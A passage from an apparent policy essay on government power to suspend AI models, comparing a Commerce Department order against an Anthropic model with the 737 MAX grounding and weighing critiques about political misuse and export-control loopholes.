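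This is a useful example of acting first and justifying the decision afterwards. The FAA also had written standards for a safe aircraft, so Boeing knew broadly what it had to prove, whereas Anthropic heard different conditions from different officials.

But restricting a model differs from grounding an aircraft in some important ways. An attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another, whereas grounding one type of aircraft doesn't cause another type to crash. Airline passengers can usually take another plane, but a hospital that loses Mythos 5 may have no equally good way to find flaws in its own systems. And since every model has some jailbreak, a rule that restricted any model with a known defect would restrict all of them.

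Repairing a suspended model should also take weeks, rather than the 20 months it took for the 737 MAX. Airlines had to modify each plane, whereas a developer can protect every user at once by installing a new classifier on its own servers. However, developers cannot suspend an open-weight model once they have released its weights.

### Should the government have this power at all?

The R Street Institute thinks the June order created a tool that any administration could use against any company it found inconvenient, without having to show actual harm. Freedom Bunker quotes a related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei's November plan is where he writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also fears that large companies would write rules that smaller competitors couldn't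 afford to follow.

Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier developers, and in his June essay he asked for protection against political favouritism. But he did not define that protection, which matters more than the exact damage threshold because an official who wants to punish a company can usually find a jailbreak to cite.

Rejecting a new law wouldn't remove the danger that R Street describes, since the Commerce Department has already used export controls to the same effect and still claims the right to do so. Requiring a judge's approval would be an improvement only if the law also prevented Commerce from using export controls to avoid that requirement. Anthropic's October draft, as CNA describes it, would bar every department except Commerce from suspending a model. The June letter came from Commerce, and it formally required a licence for exports rather than a suspension. Unless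 the final text covers such letters, a future commerce secretary could send another one without a judge's approval.
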